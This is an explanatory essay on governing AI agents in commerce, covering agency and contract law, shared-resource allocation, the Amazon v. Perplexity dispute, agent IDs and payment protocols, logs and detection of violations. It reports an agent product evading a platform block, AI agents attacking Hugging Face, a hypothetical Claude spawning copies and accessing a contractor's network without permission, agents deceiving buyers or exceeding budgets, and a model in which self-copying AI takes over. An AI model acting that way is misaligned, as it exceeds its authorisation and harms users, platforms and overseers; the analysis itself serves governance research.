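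These rules assign agents' deals to people and companies, but lawyers disagree about how much this controls the agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) starts from problems that arise whenever one party acts for another. An agent may know things its principal does not, may have to use its own judgment, and may be disloyal. Employers deal with these problems by tying pay to results, supervising the work, and suing or dismissing people who misbehave. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, whose decisions people cannot interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. He wants new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents more visible and establish who is liable for them.

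Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to manage software with incentives and penalties designed for people. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for engineering that can prevent them. Much of this engineering already exists in online commerce. To buy from an online shop, an agent has to send a request through an application programming interface, or API, which accepts only certain kinds of request, and the shop's server decides whether to carry it out. Desai and Riedl say such controls are arguably stronger than the law's hold over a human agent. They also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on human agents, which they say is missing from current computer science.

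An API can enforce the spending limit if the retailer's payment server declines anything above $10,000, and nobody has to understand why the agent overspent. But the two agents may already have agreed on the order in their messages, and under section 14 that can be enough for a contract. In that case, the server blocks the payment, but the retailer still owes the money and the wholesaler can sue. To prevent the contract as well, the retailer would have to pass every acceptance through a server that checks the amount, or tell sellers in advance that its agent cannot place larger orders.

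A server also enforces only the rules of whoever runs it. The retailer's server protects the retailer, and the wholesaler has no commercial reason to build one that stops its own agent from exaggerating the quality of the tools. Loyalty does not solve this problem, because an agent can deceive a buyer out of loyalty to the seller. Protecting the buyer requires a rule that applies to both sides, set by a shared platform or by law.

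Kolt's doubts about interpretability matter less here than they do between a principal and its own agent. The wholesaler can sue the retailer without knowing why the agent ordered $14,000 worth of tools, provided it can prove the order and the retailer can pay. Interpretability matters more to the retailer, which has to stop the agent from doing it again. Speed is a problem for both. In the Quoine case, the exchange had settled all 13 trades before anyone there noticed, and agents could make far more deals overnight.

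### Disputes at machine speed

Contract law is limited as a deterrent because it aims to compensate rather than punish. Suppose the two agents in the shared-service example have promised not to overuse the service, and their principals are liable if they break that promise. If A alone overuses it, A gains 3 and B loses 5. Courts in common-law countries normally award enough to put the injured party where it would have been had the other kept its promise, so A would owe B 5. That deters A only if B has at least a 60% chance of recovering the money, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. At the 20% chance used earlier, damages would have to be 15. The parties cannot solve this by writing that figure into their contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above the likely loss.

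Small claims are often not worth pursuing. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first booking to the decision and paid 125 Canadian dollars in tribunal fees, which Air Canada had to reimburse. The typical item in Project Deal sold for a fraction of those fees. An agent that cheated in thousands of sales of that size might never face a lawsuit.

Platforms can act faster by writing their own rules for cancelling bad trades, and the Model Law leaves these rules in force. Quoine tried to do this with a risk statement on its website, which said that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but its user agreement described completed orders as irreversible. The Singapore Court of Appeal found no contract term that allowed Quoine to cancel the trades on its own authority. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for automated contracts between businesses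 in a European Law Institute project, but the Institute has not yet approved them.

Arbitration, in which the parties agree in advance to accept a private adjudicator's decision, is another alternative to the courts. In April 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) published *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, a notice presenting a paper by its president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines designed for other purposes to disputes between agents, with costly and inconsistent results. They want the companies building this kind of commerce to create the missing legal infrastructure first. The association, which has an obvious interest in the subject, has also published a white paper on what it calls a Legal Context Protocol. The notice does not announce a procedure for deciding cases as fast as agents trade.

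Arbitration also depends on an agreement to arbitrate. If the retailer says its agent had no authority to place the order, it can say the same about the arbitration clause the agent accepted with the order.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose settling questions of authority before an agent acts. They point out that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each agent under the name of an identified person or company and cryptographically link it to legal documents that a computer can evaluate while the agent is running. These documents could include the laws that apply to a particular act. The responsible party could revoke the agent's authority.

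In the power-tool example, such a system could check the $14,000 order against the $10,000 limit before the retailer's agent accepted the deal. If the wholesaler could also see the limit, it could not later claim to have reasonably believed the limit was higher. A numerical limit is easy to check, but a clause requiring tools of "reasonable quality" needs interpretation. In the CT-Bench experiments, contracts that a model had to interpret did worse than contracts written in code.

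Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits and empirical validation as an open question. An unregistered agent could still make a deal, and under section 14 its lack of registration would not prevent a contract from forming.

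## Quotas, access rights and other property-like claims on resources

An agent cannot usefully promise to leave server time for others until somebody has decided how much it may use. Among people, property law settles many such questions. Ownership is a bundle of separate rights, and the three that matter most here are the rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it and to transfer it. A person can hold some of these rights without the others. A tenant, for example, can live in a flat and keep strangers out, but usually cannot sell it.

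### Holding a right without owning anything

A platform can give an agent each of these rights by technical means. An access key, a secret code that a service checks before answering a request, lets the agent use the service, and a quota limits how much it can use. The platform can exclude others on an account's behalf by reserving capacity for that account. It can permit transfer by letting an agent move part of its allowance to another account or issue a second key with narrower powers.

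The agent's principal, not the agent, holds whatever legal claim goes with the account. That claim is usually weaker than property because it can be enforced only against the platform, on terms the platform wrote. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* describes a suit by two subscribers over plans that Anthropic had advertised as giving five or 20 times more usage than a cheaper one. They say the multiples applied to each five-hour session but not to the weekly caps. Anthropic replied that reasonable customers would understand the figures to mean usage per session. A judge allowed their breach of contract claim and two others to proceed. If an agent running on such a plan reached a cap, the platform would refuse its requests, and only the subscriber could sue.

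### Four ways to divide a scarce service

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests an hour, and ten competing firms each run an agent that uses it. The simplest rule is a fixed quota of 100 requests an hour for each firm. The service needs only a meter and a list of claimants to enforce this, but an agent with little to do wastes its share. The rule is also easy to cheat if the list counts accounts instead of firms. If one firm opens ten more accounts, there are 20 claimants and the quota falls to 50. That firm now gets 550 requests an hour, while each rival gets half of what it had before. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and the service can stop it only with some proof that different accounts belong to different firms.

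Tradable quotas reduce the waste. If a request is worth 1 cent to one firm and 5 cents to another, a sale at any price in between benefits both. The platform has to record and honour the transfers. But trade also makes splitting more profitable, because a firm can sell the extra requests it does not need.

Trade also allows hoarding. Suppose a request is worth 2 cents to each of nine firms, and a tenth firm would earn an extra $30 an hour if the others could not serve their customers. The tenth firm can buy all 900 of their requests at 3 cents each, for $27, and leave them unused. Each seller gets more than the requests are worth to it, but the sellers' customers lose service. A platform can cap how much anyone holds or let unused requests expire, though a cap again depends on an accurate record of who holds what.

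In an auction, the platform sells each hour's capacity to the highest bidders. If every winner pays the highest losing bid, a bidder that wants a single unit does best by bidding what the unit is worth to it, since its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidders that want many units can still gain by asking for fewer, which lowers the price. Opening extra accounts helps less than it does under a quota, because each account pays for what it wins. The weakness of auctions is that they favor bidders that start with more money. A clinic with $5 to spend loses to an advertiser with $50, however badly the clinic needs the hour.

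The users can also manage the resource together as a commons, setting limits and adjusting them as conditions change. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had run this way for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the lasting ones tended to have clear membership, rules that users could help change, monitoring, and penalties that started small. AI agents are poorly suited to this arrangement in one respect, because an agent started for one afternoon's work has no stake in next month's supply.

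### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the early benchmark in which language models often exhausted a shared resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The fish population collapses if less than five tons remain, and a full run lasts 12 months.

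The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely (10 tons per agent), because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the second month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each has caught 32 tons, but would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

Piatti and colleagues attributed the models' failures largely to an inability to work out how a catch would affect the group in the long term. Models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did, and worse when they could not talk to each other. A fine would have been poorly suited to agents that misjudged these effects, although it might be the right remedy for agents that understood them and overfished anyway.

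Curvo and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. Large models could sustain the resource with or without the extra prompt, while small ones failed without it. In mixed groups, the stronger models could lead the weaker ones to behave similarly. In the 2026 pond experiments by Huang and colleagues, selfish agents that could make catch limits binding often set them far too low. All these tests fix the number of fishers in advance, and none let an agent register a second boat under another name, so they don't show how a commons would survive if agents could do so.

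### Auctions with equal budgets

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025), by a group largely from Google DeepMind, describes a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with each other. It classifies such economies by whether people designed them or they simply emerged, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. The group expects that, on the current path, a highly permeable one will emerge without anybody having planned it.

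Tomašev and colleagues' main proposal for allocating scarce resources is an auction in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of virtual currency. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Suppose each agent gets 100 credits. An advertiser's agent wants ten different hours of a scarce resource and bids 10 credits for each, while a clinic's agent urgently needs one of those hours and bids 80. The clinic wins that hour, because the bids reflect how each user ranks its own needs. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", markets that people would set up to direct agents towards a shared goal.

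Equal budgets bring back the problem of splitting, which ordinary auctions largely avoid, because each additional identity gets another 100 credits. If the advertiser can buy credits from other users for dollars, its wealth gives it an advantage again, and a ban on such sales would be hard to enforce because the two principals could settle payment elsewhere. Equal budgets also don't correct for differences in the agents' abilities. In Project Deal everyone had $100, but people with the stronger model still got better prices.

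Another objection is that prices may stop reflecting what people want. An agent has an imperfect idea of what its user wants, so its bids contain mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain that these mistakes do little harm to prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But agents built on the same few models are likely to make the same mistakes, which may not average out.

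Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme failure, from a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes (2023). AI machines in this model can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium the fast copiers take over, all production goes into making more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result requires that buyers cannot perfectly tell the machines apart and that nothing outside the market restrains copying. A budget that copies have to share would be one such restraint.

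### Agent Contracts: budgets that subagents must share

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a budget of this kind. Its opening example is an engineering team's four-agent research system, which ran up a $47,000 bill because two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit, and nobody was watching the cost.

An Agent Contract is a seven-part specification that software checks while an agent works. The input and output examples in the table describe an agent that reviews code. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token.

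| Part | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O, output | What it must deliver, and the minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and a verdict, with 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S, skills | Which tools it may use | Tools for analysing data, but not for making payments |
| R, resources | How much it may consume | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, $5 |
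| T, time | When it starts and how long it may run | 60 seconds |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions that must reach a threshold | All items processed, accuracy above 95% |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A spent budget, a cancellation |

The skills and resources correspond to a right of use, and an agent can transfer part of that right by issuing subcontracts. Under the conservation rule, the subagents' budgets for each resource cannot add up to more than the parent's. An agent that creates ten helpers therefore has to divide its allowance among them, and creating more helpers does not increase the total.

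Suppose an orchestrator, the agent that divides up a job, has 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan suggest a reserve of 10 to 15%, so the orchestrator holds back 10,000. It splits the other 90,000 among a researcher, an analyst and a writer in the ratio 4:3:2, giving them 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. It also limits the researcher to six web searches. If the researcher finishes after 34,000 tokens, its unused 6,000 go into the reserve, which grows to 16,000. If the analyst needs 38,000, it can then draw the extra 8,000 from the reserve. If the writer uses its full 20,000, the job uses 92,000 tokens in total.

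Ye and Tan tested a three-agent system like this on 50 research topics and found no violation of the conservation rule. This was to be expected, because the software checks the rule when it hands out the budgets, so only a bug could have broken it. Agents can still use more than their budgets. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. The monitor can count the tokens used by a call to the model only when the call ends, so a single large call can overshoot the limit. If the researcher in the example did the same, it would use up the reserve and another 6,000 tokens, leaving the other two agents with 44,000 between them instead of the 50,000 in their contracts.

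The largest reduction in token use came in an experiment with 70 programming problems, in which one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair had a limit of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on what they had left. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, and the variance was 525 times lower. The share of problems solved was also lower, at 52.9% instead of 60.0%, but a difference of that size could be due to chance in a sample this small.

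The token limit probably contributed little to this. Contracted runs used less than a tenth of their 50,000 tokens on average, and their use varied little, so few can have come near the limit. The cap on rounds and the budget updates are more likely causes, but the experiment changed everything at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Ye and Tan halt an agent that exceeds its budget rather than penalising it, because an agent created for one task will no longer exist when a penalty would apply. This preventive approach works within one organisation, where a single party owns the whole budget. Competing principals have no common parent except the platform they all use. A platform could treat each principal as a parent and make all of that principal's agents share one allowance. This would stop a principal from gaining resources by adding agents within an account, but not by opening new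 accounts. The platform can also shut a principal out by setting its allowance at zero.

### Who may shut an agent out: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon has tried to enforce its access rules against Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. Amazon complained that Comet did neither and that Comet's activity was indistinguishable from a human customer's.

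Amazon alleges that it first tried a technical barrier, blocking Perplexity's Comet from customer accounts on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded the block, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet endangered customers' data and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to block a rival product because agents do not look at advertisements.

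Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a protected computer without authorization, and on a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She followed *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook sued a company that entered its site with users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it heard the appeal.

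On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, as Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes. The browser runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with navigation instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. Amazon argued that the instructions made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The judges held that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, because the statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

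The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' statement that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The court might also rule differently on an agent whose instructions went directly from the developer's servers to the shop.

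Acting against users is awkward for a shop because they are its customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended some users' accounts and then reversed course. It also cites the airline Ryanair's suit against Booking Holdings, in which a court held that a company can be liable under the anti-hacking statute for directing or inducing someone else's unauthorized access. A shop might be able to use that ruling to hold an agent's developer liable, but only if the user's access was itself unlawful.

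There is disagreement about how much power platforms should have to exclude agents. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would undermine competition. Both arguments have force when the platform competes with the agent it excludes. The same power lets a server's owner block an abusive agent and lets a dominant shop block an agent that would find its customers a better price. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer. He writes that server operators need a right to keep out hostile traffic but will claim a broader right than they need.

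The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10 after Amazon asked for a rehearing. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21 and now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

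On December 1 the trial judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The decision does not settle whether Perplexity broke the law.

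## Identifying agents and detecting violations

A shop cannot exclude or penalise an agent that it mistakes for a human customer. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes an example from a webinar by Indicio, which sells digital-identity software. A traveller gives her household AI agent the login for her frequent-flyer account, and one night the agent redeems 120,000 miles. Her husband may have asked it to look for a flight, or a thief may have hijacked the account. The airline can see only that somebody redeemed the miles. Real airlines have responded to this uncertainty in opposite ways. United said on November 11, 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents, while Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible.

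A monitoring system would let a business admit agents and still enforce its rules. Suppose a wholesale marketplace forbids buyers to reserve stock they do not intend to buy, because doing so keeps the stock from competing buyers. A retailer tells its purchasing agent to buy 100 drills. The agent passes the search to a comparison agent run by another company, which reserves 100 drills with each of six sellers. The retailer needs only one lot, so five reservations lapse. To enforce its rule, the marketplace has to recognise the agents, find out what each was told to do, distinguish this case from thousands of ordinary cancellations, and have someone review it.

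### What an agent's ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents present an ID made up of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance, roughly a single chat session, as a tail number refers to one aircraft. The attributes are any useful facts about the instance, and the paper suggests starting with a description of the underlying system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

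A marketplace can rely on an ID only if it was not altered in transit, came from its stated issuer, and belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and digital signatures can largely establish these three facts. The marketplace must also trust the issuer, but these methods cannot show that the issuer deserves trust. Even a trustworthy issuer may attach facts to the ID that are wrong or out of date.

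*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds two things that an ID could carry. One is identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

The other is certification, in which somebody vouches for a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. A certificate's reliability depends on the certifier. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites, found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

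An ID also does little to deter violations if an agent can replace it with a clean one. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes non-transferable identities, so that an agent's record and any sanctions stay attached to it when its owner redeploys it.

### Signatures and mandates in 2026

Companies have built parts of this system, but nobody has built all of it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft internet standard from the Web Bot Auth working group. An automated program signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. Mastercard already includes these signatures in its checklist for merchants that want to serve agents.

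A key identifies its holder but doesn't show whether the holder is trustworthy, so Visa adds a list of agents it has approved. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant that verifies an agent's signature can conclude that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the agent also indicates whether it intends to browse or buy and whether its user already has an account with the merchant.

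Neither signature shows that the retailer wanted the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed permissions called mandates. The retailer would first sign an open mandate, which records its limits before a purchase is chosen, such as a $10,000 budget for drills. When its agent settled on an offer, it would sign a closed mandate, which authorises that one order and contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the order the seller had signed. Anyone checking the mandates could see whether somebody had changed the order and whether it fitted the budget, so an order for $14,000 should fail the check.

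The mandate cannot show that the retailer correctly described what it wanted. If the retailer wrote only "drills", an order for the wrong kind of drill would pass. AP2 also would not detect the violation in this example, because the agent let five reservations lapse without paying for anything.

Other protocols focus on the payment. Under x402, a server answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported volume of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period. Another protocol, ACP, gives the agent a payment token that expires after a set time and works only for a particular merchant, checkout session and amount.

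| Standard | What a valid message shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a particular key sent the request | Whose instructions the program is following |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent on Visa's list sent the request, and nobody altered it | Whether the user wanted this purchase |
| AP2 | The purchase fits limits that the user signed | Whether the limits say what the user meant, and what the agent does without paying |
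| x402 | The payer signed a payment for this resource | Which person or company is behind the payer |

A transaction may be wrong even when every message in it is valid. For example, if a connection fails and an agent tries again, two valid payments could go through for a single order. Jiang and colleagues modelled x402, AP2, ACP and a fourth protocol, MPP, in software that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result. Their 86 tests reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. These findings are about models of the protocols, but the researchers confirmed ten representative ones with working code or similar demonstrations.

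The standards are still changing. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, set up a working group on authenticating agents and began developing payment specifications from AP2 and a related Mastercard framework. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a possible demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) and received about 650. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the agency is still looking for baseline requirements, such as ways to tell agents from people and to establish that someone delegated a task to an agent.

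### Recording each handoff

Once the marketplace knows which agents it dealt with, it has to find out why they acted as they did. A log of the drill purchase might contain these entries.

| Handoff | Message |
|---|---|
| Retailer to purchasing agent | Buy 100 drills for at most $10,000 |
| Purchasing agent to comparison agent | Find offers and hold them until I choose |
| Comparison agent to marketplace | Reserve 100 drills with each of six sellers |
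| Comparison agent to purchasing agent | Six offers, with prices |
| Purchasing agent to marketplace | Buy from one seller |

The marketplace's records contain only the third and fifth entries, which suggest that the comparison agent decided to tie up the stock. The second entry shows that it was following a request, and the first shows that the retailer never asked for any reservations.

Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that regulators should require logs wherever one agent hands work to another. Each entry would record which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced, which developer built it and what limits were in force at the time. It would also record when the agent acted, since the order of events may determine who caused what. Srinivasan points out that common formats for recording agents' actions already exist, but no law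 requires anyone to use them. She also argues that logs need reliable identities, because without them even a perfect record cannot connect a harmful act to the party responsible.

A log is also useless in a dispute if it is missing or somebody has edited it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a specification for using AP2 in online shopping, treats stored mandates as evidence of the user's consent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists among the protocol's security requirements that these records stay available, attributable and protected against tampering. If only the retailer keeps the log, it controls evidence that might incriminate it. One remedy is for the retailer to deposit a hash of each entry with an outsider immediately. The hash doesn't reveal the entry's contents to the outsider, but if anyone later changes the entry, it will no longer match the hash.

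### Who holds the records and who may see them

Usually no single party has the whole record. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that the operator of an affected service can see what an agent did to it, while the company hosting the model can see the model's inputs and outputs and the account that paid for them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. Nobody knew that the intrusion and the anomalies were connected until the two investigations converged.

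Pooling the logs could help detect violations but would expose a great deal about innocent people. If an agent shows the same key everywhere, websites can follow its user from one to the next. If businesses check each agent against a central list, whoever runs the list can see every booking. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a less intrusive way to investigate scam calls, in which the telephone company records an agent's ID with each call and the police obtain a warrant before they read the deployer's logs.

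Businesses have their own reasons to keep logs private. A seller that could read the retailer's log would learn that the retailer was willing to pay $10,000. An agent's standing instructions may also contain trade secrets. And if competing retailers pooled their complete logs, each would see the others' prices and orders, which is the information a cartel needs.

The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that the three companies are developing common standards for identifying and verifying agents, but each will keep its own risk controls. All three may therefore recognise an agent but disagree about whether to accept its payment. Information about what the user authorised is harder to share. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* notes that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely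 exchange it. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has proposed a service for registering and retrieving this information.

A log holder could also answer a narrow question without handing over the log. The marketplace might ask whether the retailer had authorised more than one reservation and receive only a yes or no. But it would have to trust whoever gave the answer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes privacy-preserving analysis of an agent's behaviour log as an open problem.

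### Ten thousand false alarms

A detector compares the records with the rule. In the drill example, it might flag any buyer that lets more than three reservations lapse in a day. It could also flag a builder whose client cancelled a project.

Even a small rate of such errors matters when violations are rare. Suppose the marketplace handles a million interactions, of which 100 break the rule. Its detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other interactions.

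| | Violations | Permitted interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, and fewer than one in 100 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check them all. Catching every violation would add only five correct alarms, whereas halving the rate of wrongful flags would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 permitted interactions.

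The marketplace could also check only the types of interaction in which violations are more common. Suppose 10,000 of the interactions are unusually large orders, and these include 50 of the violations. The same detector would then raise about 48 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. But the marketplace would miss the other 50 violations. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly recommends focusing ID requirements on large financial transactions and on services through which agents contact people.

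Payment companies already face this problem. An assistant planning a trip may book flights, a hotel and a car with several merchants after its user approves once, and a bank could mistake the cluster of purchases for fraud. The Paypers' *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* reports that Mastercard is testing a score in the United States that estimates the likelihood that an agent started a transaction. Further signals would alert banks and merchants to purchases unusual enough to need review. The announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Mastercard's system.

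Few measurements have been published, and the best available one covers only how often an agent can be traced to the right account after somebody has noticed harmful behaviour. Chocron and colleagues had an investigator place a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, in a message that an agent would read. The company hosting the model then searched its logs from around that time for the string and the account behind it. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator was not trying to avoid it. This result does not show how reliably a marketplace could tell whether six reservations broke its rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

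### What wrongful penalties do to deterrence

False alarms do the most damage when a platform punishes agents without first checking whether the alarm is correct. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that people who rely too heavily on insecure IDs may accuse innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to defend themselves. It advises investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Wrongful penalties also make a rule harder to enforce, because they lower what an agent earns by obeying it. In the shared-service example, the penalty F has to satisfy (p − q) × F ≥ 3, where p is the chance that an overusing agent pays it and q is the chance that an innocent one does. An agent that holds back then earns 6 − q × F on average instead of 6. The table shows how the minimum penalty rises and these earnings fall as q increases, with p fixed at 20%.

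| Chance that an innocent agent pays | Penalty needed | What an agent earns on average by holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 6 |
| 5% | 20 | 5 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 15% | 60 | −3 |

At 10%, an agent that obeys the rule earns no more than it would if both agents overused the service without enforcement. At 15%, it loses money by taking part, so its principal would do better to withdraw it. At 20%, no penalty can deter overuse, because an agent is equally likely to pay it whether or not it obeys the rule.

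The marketplace's detector does well by this measure. If every alarm automatically led to a penalty, p would be 95% and q would be 1%, so a penalty of about 3.2 would deter a violation worth 3. Yet 99% of those penalized would be innocent, because innocent parties outnumber violators by almost 10,000 to one. The penalty would still deter violations because deterrence depends on how likely each party is to be punished. As it deterred more of them, the innocent share would rise further, since there would be fewer violators to catch while the false alarms continued.

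Review can correct most of these errors with little loss of deterrence. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the real violations and clear 99% of the innocent, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. They would penalise about 86 violators and 100 innocent parties, instead of 95 and 9,999. To deter violations as well as before, the penalty would only have to rise from 3.2 to 3.5. But if the reviewers saw only the records that led to the detector's mistakes, they would probably repeat many of them. Logs from the other parties help because they add new evidence, such as the purchasing agent's request to hold every offer.

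The result also depends on having enough reviewers. If the marketplace could examine only 1,000 of the 10,094 alarms, chosen at random, a violator's chance of paying the penalty would fall to about 8.5%. The penalty would then have to be about 35, almost four times what an account holding 9 could pay.

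## Tracing harm to an agent and to the people behind it

A reviewer who confirms that an agent broke a rule still has to find somebody to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets the Claude app speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with the household's Alexa and a group of small open-source Qwen agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

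It isn't clear how many agents took part. Claude and its copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. If they shared a goal with the Qwen agents, the whole group might count as one.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator may need to establish. Thin identity links an agent's act to the person or company responsible for it. Thick identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals.

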